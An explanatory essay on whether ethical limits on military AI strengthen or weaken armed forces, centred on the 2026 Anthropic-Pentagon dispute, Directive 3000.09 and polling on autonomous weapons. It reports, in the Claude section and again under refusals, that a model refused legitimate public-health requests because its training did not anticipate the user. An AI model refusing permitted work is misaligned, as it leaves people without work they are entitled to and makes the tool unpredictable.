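# Ethical Constraints on Military AI: Strategic Asset or Liability?

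## What counts as an ethical constraint on military AI

Ethical constraints on military AI are limits on what an armed force's AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, adopted to protect people from wrongful harm or to keep a human answerable for the use of force. Governments put these limits into law and policy, companies put them into contracts, and engineers build them into software and weapons. People disagree about whether such limits weaken or strengthen the side that accepts them.

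In early 2026, the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) disagreed over what counts as an ethical constraint on military AI. Anthropic supplied its language model Claude to the department under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted both bans dropped. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems on security grounds. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in the supporting memorandum that terms stricter than the law made Anthropic a greater risk, and that the company might disable or alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the bans to what the company knew about how its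 models fail. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both positions in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and ruled mostly for the company.

Amodei's argument about weapons was partly about engineering, as arguments in this field often are. In 2020, the Department of Defense adopted AI Ethical Principles that call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, so a system that works badly is an ethical problem by the department's own standards.

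### Where a limit can sit

The broadest limits come from the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law. Three of its rules matter most in targeting. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. These duties fall on states and people, whatever tool they use, so a commander cannot pass them to a machine.

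Governments also set their own policies, which can be stricter than the law and are easier to change. According to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, the United States, Britain and NATO each have their own policy wording on human control over AI targeting, but all three rest on "one legal substrate".

A supplier can add further constraints by contract, through a usage policy that forbids certain uses of its model. In January 2026, Hegseth moved to abolish these constraints by instructing the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

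The remaining layers are in the machine itself and can be called built-in constraints. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that training on networks the supplier never sees. Separate software can monitor a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, and may be able to block them. Designers can also make a weapon wait for a human action before it fires. One example is Anduril's Altius drone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, notes that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether it attacks.

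A written limit works only if people follow it, but a constraint built into the system also restricts people who never agreed to it, sometimes including those with a good reason for their request.

### The layers in Claude and Claude Gov

Claude is a convenient example because it has two versions with different limits, a commercial one and Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security users. The U.S. District Court described three layers of protection in the commercial version and found that Claude Gov has some of them too.

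| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Can this layer change what Claude Gov does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Alignment techniques meant to make the model follow human values and intentions | A model that Anthropic trained and tailored for government work | Yes, through whatever refusals the training left in |
| Runtime monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see | No |
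| Usage policy | A list of forbidden applications | A shorter list, which permits foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but bans the two disputed uses | No; the limit is purely contractual |

Lin also found that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of switching off or rewriting the model during an operation, as Michael's memorandum envisaged, and the government backed away from that scenario in court. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

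In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice or negligence. Still, the case illustrates the realistic operational worry that a model may refuse a legitimate task because its training did not anticipate who would be asking. Testing before deployment can catch some of these cases, but hardly all of them.

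The two bans that caused the dispute belonged to the weakest layer of constraint. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The bans therefore could not have halted a mission or stopped an official who chose to ignore them from using the model in a forbidden way.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets,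 that an operator has chosen. People often describe the same scheme as a human out of the loop, on the loop or in the loop.

The central rule is that all these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, already contained the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and must judge that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon may then operate by itself, without a person approving each shot. According to Just Security, the American delegation told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard is deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies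 with the setting.

Nor does the directive ban anything outright. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. What it imposes is a set of conditions:

- The developers must test the weapon realistically, against adversaries who adapt.
- The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input.
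- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

The last condition, senior review, has sizeable gaps. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel, which includes missiles and drones but not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waivers and called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. By contrast, an article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of "loops" is misleading because it implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack.

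The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". This does not require eliminating the risk by never engaging. The wording of the constraint therefore includes a trade-off with military effect.

The directive may have changed in 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 version is the latest available to the public. A 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

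Congress may also decide the matter itself rather than leave it to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the human-judgement standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Lawmakers were still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

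### Weapons and the software that advises on them

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or plans, and a person makes the decision. What language models now do for armed forces is much closer to this than to autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of April 2026, nobody outside the Pentagon knew of any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude.

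Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, a model that gives a headquarters a ranked list of targets falls outside it, although the list may have more influence on who dies than the guidance software in any single missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, responds by proposing to treat the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security is more cautious about the remedy but agrees that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps have no clear place in the current definitions.

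Even for weapons, the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous can shift during a mission. Just Security describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the formation. But by the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is arguably selecting its own targets, even though its hardware and orders haven't changed.

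### Who sets the limit and who else is bound

A one-sided limit binds only the party that adopts it, while a shared limit also binds its rivals. Directive 3000.09 is one-sided, as was Anthropic's usage policy; the law of war is shared. In practice, a shared limit becomes one-sided if a rival ignores it. The White House accuses America's competitors of roughly that, claiming that they employ military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Shared limits therefore depend heavily on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check each other's compliance.

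Ethical constraints also differ in who sets them. A state can waive or rewrite its own policy under pressure. A limit set by a supplier gives a private company some say in that choice, and Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Amodei replied that he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. NSPM-11 follows Hegseth's position by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which missions depend. The same memorandum keeps several of the administration's own limits, including a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance and a requirement that commanders answer for civil liberties.

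An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law of war in force. But the directive prohibits no type of weapon, and by April 2026 Congress had passed nothing on the military's use of AI models. Under such a clause, the main specific safeguard on using a language model in an autonomous weapon was therefore the Pentagon's own review process, which the Pentagon can waive.

### Asset and liability as claims that evidence can test

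A limit is an asset if a side fares better with it than it would have without it, and a liability if the side fares worse. Evidence can bear on that comparison in at least five places.

The most obvious test of a constraint is its effect on fighting power. A constraint is a liability if it slows a force down or leads to failed missions and lost lives, and an asset if it prevents failures, such as strikes on friendly troops or munitions fired at the wrong target, that would have done more harm than the delay. Relevant measurements are reaction times, hit rates, losses and refusal rates.

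For escalation, the test is whether a limit makes unintended or wider war less likely. A pause for human confirmation might stop a false alarm from turning into an exchange of fire, but it might also tempt a rival that thinks it can win by moving faster. The effect depends partly on whether the rival can see the limit and believes in it. Strategists call an act a costly signal when it credibly shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not accept the sacrifice it requires.

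Alliances also depend on legibility, which is how well commanders, courts, allies and rivals can tell what a system will and will not do, and can establish afterwards who decided what. If limits make a system more legible, allies should be more willing to share data with it and fight beside it. This supposed benefit disappears if allies do not care about legibility, or if one country's restrictions keep its forces out of joint operations.

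Supply of technology concerns whether capable firms and engineers will work for the armed forces, and whether their products stay available in a crisis. Limits may attract companies that would otherwise stay away, but they may also lead to a break between a company and the military, as they did with Anthropic. Hegseth ordered the removal of Anthropic's model days after crediting it with "exquisite capabilities".

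Political support means the willingness of legislatures, courts and voters to fund and tolerate a programme, especially after something has gone wrong.

A single limit can score well on one of these and badly on another, and the balance between them can change with the mission. Directive 3000.09, for example, exempts a ship's defences against missile salvos from senior review because they target objects and have only seconds to respond. It does not exempt autonomous weapons that target people.

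## The case that constraints handicap the side that accepts them

The Pentagon's current leaders hold that any limit on military AI beyond what the law requires weakens the force that accepts it. The Department of War (2026) made this official policy on 9 January in a memorandum from Hegseth, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Others had already made much of the case. In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argued that the United States must lead in building AI that makes lethal decisions by itself. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska urged Silicon Valley to work for the armed forces.

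### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no estimate of either risk. Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth accepts that models may misbehave.

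Hegseth therefore orders the department to be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. One of seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. That apparently includes the senior reviews required by Directive 3000.09, which is a policy, although the published text of the memorandum does not mention the directive. Hegseth also lists test and evaluation among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed, but it is unclear whether he means faster testing or less of it.

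In a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He objects to models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and to usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for a model's objectivity and 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He also told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

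Three days later, in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* (2026), he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. This definition is much narrower than the department's 2020 principles. Hegseth dismissed "equitable AI" by name. His definition also omits traceability and governability, which roughly mean that people can examine how a system works and switch it off when it goes wrong.

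The two complaints are largely unrelated. A contract that bans the use of a model in autonomous weapons doesn't make the model's answers less truthful, so the case against usage policies needs its own arguments.

### Speed

One such argument is that the side that waits for human approval acts later. It draws on the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle, the "OODA loop", in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent can respond.

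Human approval slows each decision, and the delay grows when many decisions arrive together. Suppose 40 drones approach a base within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One operator can approve only six shots in that time, so the base needs either seven operators working without pause or a system that can fire without them. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, accepts that human approval can be too slow against incoming missiles, where any delay can be fatal. Directive 3000.09 already makes an exception for defences of this kind.

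Hill and Gerras extend the argument from missile defence to military decisions in general. They expect the pace of future war to overwhelm human decision-makers, who will take risky shortcuts that undermine the AI systems they are meant to control. Requiring human approval would then slow decisions without making them safe. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall accepted that people could supervise the AI, but thought a force would lose if those people tried to intervene.

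Experiments support the worry about shortcuts. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a 1990s flight-simulator study in which some participants had a computer aid they knew to be fallible. They noticed 59 per cent of the problems the aid failed to announce, while participants without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. In an earlier NASA simulator study, an automated checklist suggested shutting down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist.

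These results suggest that a human check can become a formality that takes time and protects nobody. French and Lindsay draw a different lesson from them than Hill and Gerras would: they want people to stay in the habit of deciding, choosing among options that AI generates.

French and Lindsay also question whether faster decisions bring any advantage, which they treat as an empirical matter. Boyd's critics, among them the military writer Jim Storr, say his cycle fits particular tactical settings such as air-to-air combat. It fits urban combat badly, because many levels of command decide at once and a bad decision made quickly may be worse than a good one made late. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the same college as Hill and Gerras, drew a similar conclusion from repeated wargames. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they warn that machines can rush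 people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

The time a force would save by dropping human approval depends on how long the other steps take. If finding and checking a target takes an hour and approval takes a minute, removing the approval saves less than 2 per cent of the total. But software is shortening the other steps. Ved Shinde, in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), credits the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which helps people find and choose targets, with making targeting decisions ten times faster. At that rate, the hour becomes six minutes, and the minute of approval becomes a seventh of the total. A force can therefore gain a great deal of speed while a person still approves each strike, but the approval delay will look like a bigger handicap as the other steps get faster.

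The speed argument is strong where seconds decide the outcome and the target is a missile or a drone. It is much weaker for planning a campaign or choosing targets in a city, where a mistake can do more harm than a delay.

### Rivals who do not share the limit

A delay matters more if the enemy doesn't have to accept it too. James Carlini, a technology strategist writing in International Policy Digest, argues that ethical limits on AI become a liability when adversaries ignore them. He says the restrained side loses tempo and may lose its power to deter. He adds that even an agreement among Washington, Moscow and Beijing would not bind militias or terrorist groups. Karp and Zamiska make a similar argument in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary that Palantir posted on X in April 2026. They write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates"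 about military technology.

Hill and Gerras give three reasons for expecting this of Russia and China in particular. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, and machines can make up for the resulting shortage of soldiers. Authoritarian rulers also have reason to fear their own armies, since troops can refuse orders or stage a coup, and autonomous weapons would put more force under central control. Finally, each government fears that the United States will develop these weapons first. Hill and Gerras think this fear will probably override any reservations that Russian and Chinese leaders share with the West about letting machines kill.

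They call the moral argument against such weapons compelling, but think moral objections have rarely stopped anyone from developing a weapon. In their view, governments do better at controlling the use of a weapon once both sides have it. They want the United States to prepare a new kind of arms control while it builds the systems, because "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms". They therefore object to limits that one side adopts alone and to limits on development, but agreed limits on use could still be worth having.

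The argument assumes that the limit reduces performance, which would give an edge to a rival without it. But if the limit mainly prevents failures, the rival is the one with the handicap. Pfaff describes such a failure in Iraq, where some American units used software to choose the safest routes for convoys. One route was so dangerous that convoys stopped using it. Because the software then had no recent attacks to count there, it rated the route as safe and recommended it. Insurgents attacked a convoy that followed the advice, and American soldiers died. Requiring someone to compare the recommendation with the route's history would have slowed the convoy a little and might have saved those lives.

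Some limits still have drawbacks. Pfaff, who is at the Army War College, concedes that human control usually prevents a force from using the technology's full capability. Carlini's evidence for such drawbacks is the Vietnam War, where he says restrictive rules of engagement caused friction for American forces. He does not show how much difference the rules made, or that looser ones would have brought better results.

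The assumption also has to hold for each limit separately. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare could plausibly give a rival an edge if the model were good enough at such warfare. Its other ban, on mass surveillance of Americans, seems unlikely to help a foreign army on the battlefield.

Hill and Gerras would settle such questions by requiring military AI to beat human experts in rigorous, realistic trials, which they admit it may fail even after decades of effort. Hegseth's memorandum fits poorly with this proposal if his attack on "blockers" means less testing, since only testing can show whether a system performs better without the limit.

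### Tools that may decline a lawful order

Commanders plan on equipment doing the same thing every time. A model may refuse a legitimate request, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the user may discover this only in the middle of an operation. A commander who expects refusals has to keep a backup ready or leave the model out of urgent work, and either way the force loses some of the model's benefit.

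Needing a supplier's permission raises a similar problem. Michael declared in court that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to one of its bans. If exceptions would have worked that way, an officer would have good reason to object, because a phone call to a company is a poor step to have in a military plan.

The "any lawful use" clause would remove the need for permission but not the model's refusals, because a new contract does not retrain the model. The department would still have to find those refusals by testing.

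Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days makes this harder. Each new model may refuse different things, and the testers have less time to find out which. An older model whose refusals everyone knows could be more useful in an emergency than a better one that arrived last week.

A tool that never refuses can still be unreliable. In June 2007, the US Army sent to Iraq three remotely controlled robots that could aim guns at targets automatically. According to Pfaff, the troops reportedly never used them because the guns moved when they should not have. Commanders need to know both that a system will carry out a lawful order and that it won't do something else. Removing refusals helps only with the first, and some of the training that produces refusals may help with the second.

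### Who decides how wars are fought

Even a perfectly predictable limit may be set by the wrong people. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war. But nobody elected the executives who write a company's usage policy, and they can change it without asking the public. Hegseth's complaint about a veto rests on this point, and President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

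Karp and Zamiska reach a similar position by arguing from what engineers owe their country. "If a U.S. Marine asks for a better rifle, we should build it," they write, and they think the same of software. In their view, the country can keep debating whether a war is right, but engineers should not settle the debate by withholding equipment. In the book, they trace this duty to the military money that helped build Silicon Valley. For a time after the Second World War, companies in Santa Clara County produced all the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Karp and Zamiska complain that today's engineers live under American military protection without bearing any of the burden.

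Karp has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Nation (2025) pointed out that his programme would bring Palantir and similar companies billions of dollars in public money. This is a reason to be wary of his account of the threat, though it does not refute his argument about who should decide.

A supplier that declines some work has no veto if the customer can go elsewhere. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse intelligence, after its employees protested. Palantir took on the work (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Amodei offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it wanted a different supplier, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon was free to choose one. The veto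 complaint would be stronger if only one or two companies could supply a vital capability and all of them imposed the same ban.

The authority argument also leaves open what the limits should be. Members of Congress are elected too, and if they passed a law requiring human judgement over the use of force, nobody could object that a company had imposed it. The argument counts against limits set by suppliers, but it gives no reason to think that a limit set by Congress would be a handicap.

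### Defeat as the worse moral outcome

Some supporters of unconstrained military AI think the constraints are themselves unethical. Karp and Zamiska argue that free societies need "hard power" to survive and that software will supply it in this century. They credit American military supremacy with helping to prevent a war between great powers for nearly a century. "Purity comes at a cost," they write of those who would keep business and the state apart. If a country's scruples about weapons allow a harsher power to defeat it, its citizens may lose the rights those scruples were meant to honour.

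Pfaff makes a more limited version of the argument. States have a duty to defend their citizens, and they owe their soldiers every advantage and the least possible risk. A ban that puts those soldiers in greater danger, or makes them less likely to succeed, is therefore "its own kind of moral failure". The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the laws of war better than people do because they feel no fear, rage or desire for revenge. If he is right, insisting on human control could also lead to more civilian deaths.

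Karp and Zamiska also expect AI to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, so that strength prevents war. Shinde doubts that this will be simple, and retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 had carried autonomous weapons that would fire on any Soviet ship crossing the line. Moscow would in theory have borne the whole responsibility for starting a war, but Washington would have had to convince the Soviets that it was not bluffing about the weapons' autonomy. The weapons might also have fired by accident. Shinde adds that people can imagine a crisis from the opponent's side and step back, which he thinks machines cannot do.

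The moral argument also depends on the claim that the limit would make defeat more likely, not just on the widely shared view that losing to a brutal power would be terrible. A ban that slows some engagements by a few seconds, or sends the department to another supplier for some tasks, may have no effect on who wins. Supporters would have to show that the limit raises the risk of defeat enough to outweigh the wrongful deaths it prevents.

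In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), Pfaff thinks that a government may not ignore a technology simply because it is dangerous, since that could leave its citizens exposed. But he does not think a rival's willingness to cause unjust harm entitles a government to do the same. He argues that if states let necessity override their moral commitments whenever a competitor does, they weaken the international rules that help keep the peace, which makes war more likely and puts the citizens they meant to protect in greater danger. Pfaff therefore requires states to examine each new technology seriously, but he allows them to decide that a technology's moral harms outweigh its benefits, even if their rivals build it.

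## The case that constraints strengthen the side that accepts them

Until January 2026, Pentagon policy treated ethical limits as a way to get more use out of AI. In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets for responsible AI. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), these mainly call for oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. In June 2022, the Pentagon issued a Responsible AI strategy for carrying them out. The strategy began from the premise that the department "cannot maintain its competitive advantage" without becoming ready for AI, as quoted in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023). Its stated goal was trust, because if they distrust a system, soldiers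 will not use it well and the public will not keep supporting it.

Hegseth's January memorandum replaced this approach without naming or formally withdrawing the 2022 strategy, though his order to bring existing guidance into line presumably covers it. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" Hegseth wanted to remove, which goes further than the memorandum's own list. The tenets are still in use, but few people are left to promote them. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

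The case for limits rests on several mechanisms that don't depend on what happens to that strategy, and any one of them could work even if the others fail.

### Predictability

Commanders can do more with a system if they know in advance what it won't do. Suppose a drone can fly for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and attacks any vehicle that it takes for a tank. It could strike anywhere within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. The commander must keep friendly vehicles out of that area or leave the drone on the ground. If engineers confine the drone to a square five kilometres on each side, and tests show that it stays there, the commander has to keep them out of only 25 square kilometres. The drone can't attack targets outside the square, but the commander can now use it when friendly units are nearby.

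Trust can then grow with use. A unit that has no accidents with the drone will send it out more often and assign fewer people to watch it. By contrast, troops reportedly never used the US Army's armed robots in Iraq.

Supporters of limits also argue that rules speed up adoption. An official who doesn't know what the rules permit has good reason to wait, because nobody gets blamed for a weapon that was never built. Horowitz addressed this kind of uncertainty by publicly stating that Directive 3000.09 bans no particular weapon, which meant developers could go ahead if they met the conditions. The claim is plausible, but proving it would require comparing similar programmes with and without clear rules.

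The GAO's findings bear only indirectly on whether constraints strengthen the side that accepts them. Its staff surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and officials said more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them build AI responsibly. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, as NPR reported. A commander who receives an unmonitored system may not learn that its performance has slipped until it fails. The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

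The main objection to the predictability argument is that many limits are too unclear to make a system's behaviour predictable. According to Just Security, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a developer and a commander understand the term differently, a rule about such weapons may give the commander false confidence. Refusals that come from a model's training can also surprise its users, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The argument is therefore strongest for limits that engineers can state in measurable terms and test, such as the drone's five-kilometre square, and much weaker for a broad ban in a contract.

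Soldiers might also learn a system's limits by using it. The Department of War memorandum relies on this, calling for "continuous field experimentation" in which operators try new tools and developers respond within days. That should work for common faults with minor consequences, such as a badly written summary, but rare faults are harder to find. If a system fails dangerously once in every 1,000 uses, a unit that tries it 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the failure. It would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Few units will run that many before they need the system in combat, so somebody has to test it for them.

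### Accountability

Suppose a named officer must approve each strike, the system must record the decision, and a strike then kills a family in a car. The record might show that the software mistook the car for a rocket launcher without signalling any uncertainty, so engineers need to fix it. If the record instead shows that the officer ignored a warning, the officer's superiors need to retrain or punish them. A force that can tell these cases apart should repeat fewer of its mistakes, which saves munitions as well as lives. Officers who expect to explain their decisions also have a reason to check more carefully before they approve a strike.

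Without such a record, nobody might be held responsible for the mistake. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites legal scholars who worry that nobody can identify the responsible person when harm comes from an opaque mixture of people and machines. Hegseth also wants accountability, but for the timelines and results of projects. His memorandum gives each of the seven priority projects a "single accountable leader" who answers for both.

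But human approval can become a formality, as the flight-simulator studies suggested. Jungherr and colleagues note that time pressure and complexity can make oversight "more formal than meaningful". They write that for real control, a person must understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, be able to intervene, and answer for the outcome.

Faster software can leave officers too little time to check each target. An officer who checks ten proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each. If the software proposes 100 targets and the headquarters adds no staff, the officer has less than five minutes for each, even though the rule requiring human approval has not changed. Much of the force of this objection comes from reports of very short approval times in Gaza.

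Approval without real review may be worse than no approval, because the officer takes the blame for what was in effect the software's choice, and the engineers have less reason to look for a fault. A good record offers some protection, since it can show that the officer spent eight seconds on the decision, but someone has to read it and be willing to act on it. To benefit from accountability, a force must therefore investigate its own errors and give its officers enough time to decide. Investigations take effort, and giving officers more time gives up some of the speed that advocates of faster decisions want.

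### Alliances

Allied governments answer to their own laws and courts. Before a country lets its pilots strike targets an American system proposes, or feeds its radar data into that system, its lawyers need to know that the strikes will be lawful. They can judge this more easily if they know what the system cannot do and who makes the decision. The United States then gains data, bases and troops. If the lawyers have doubts, the ally may withhold its data or keep its forces out of some missions.

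In 2023, the United States introduced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, partly to build common ground of this kind. Sasha Baker, then a senior Pentagon policy official, said it offered "a basis for building common understanding", according to a news story on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. The declaration is not legally binding. In another story on the site, Horowitz, speaking for the Pentagon, said that 51 countries had joined. He described its norms, which include appropriate testing and respect for the law of war, as ones that "all countries should be able to get behind".

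The alliance argument requires evidence that governments shared data or joined operations because of the wording. The 51 signatures show only that many governments accept it.

Limits beyond the law may also do little for alliances. The American, British and NATO policies on human control all rest on the same law of war, and an "any lawful use" clause leaves that law in force. Extra limits would probably matter mainly to allies whose own rules are stricter than the law, or who don't trust how the United States interprets it. Other allies may depend so heavily on American protection that they would cooperate anyway. Limits can also hinder a coalition, because if every member must be able to take part in every mission, the strictest member's rules apply to all.

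The Pentagon's current leaders seem to expect help from allies without trying to agree on standards with them. The 2021 tenets called for working with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values". Hegseth's memorandum instead mentions allies as a source of "access, capabilities, investments, and insights".

### Support from voters, engineers and firms

Military AI needs money from legislators, who depend on voters, and it needs engineers and companies willing to build it. Supporters of limits expect all of these people to be more willing to back a force they see as restrained, and to keep up more of that support after a serious accident.

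Jungherr and colleagues provide some of the best data on voters. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The researchers chose uses that differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the AI did without a person.

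| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in the loop | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

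In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses on average and gave the lowest rating to the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Support fell most sharply when a system used lethal force without a human involved. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was especially wide in Europe. This also slightly supports the alliance argument, because European governments have to defend joint operations to these voters.

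Still, most people did not reject even the least popular use. Its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 out of 7. But the question described a defensive system, and the researchers expect more principled opposition to an offensive one.

Support for the six uses taken together was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how beneficial people thought AI was for society. It was 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force. Principled opposition to letting machines decide over life and death was almost unrelated to overall support, but it went with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who fear AI also fear being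 without it when their adversaries have it.

This fits a narrow version of the argument about voters. A rule that a person must decide when to kill matches a widespread preference, including among Americans. Limits on software that reads satellite images or plans evacuations would probably win few votes. The survey also did not test whether adopting a limit *raises* support, because the researchers questioned people only once and did not compare a restrained force with an unrestrained one. Jungherr and colleagues also cite work by Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some opposition to autonomous weapons depends on how well people expect them to perform. Those opponents might accept an autonomous weapon that worked, with or without a limit.

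Hegseth takes the opposite view of what attracts engineers. In his memorandum, he predicts that the department's faster adoption of AI will draw "the best American talent", and he does not mention ethical limits as an attraction. The protests at Google over Project Maven are evidence against his view, but Palantir's willingness to take over the work suggests that the department can find other people to do it.

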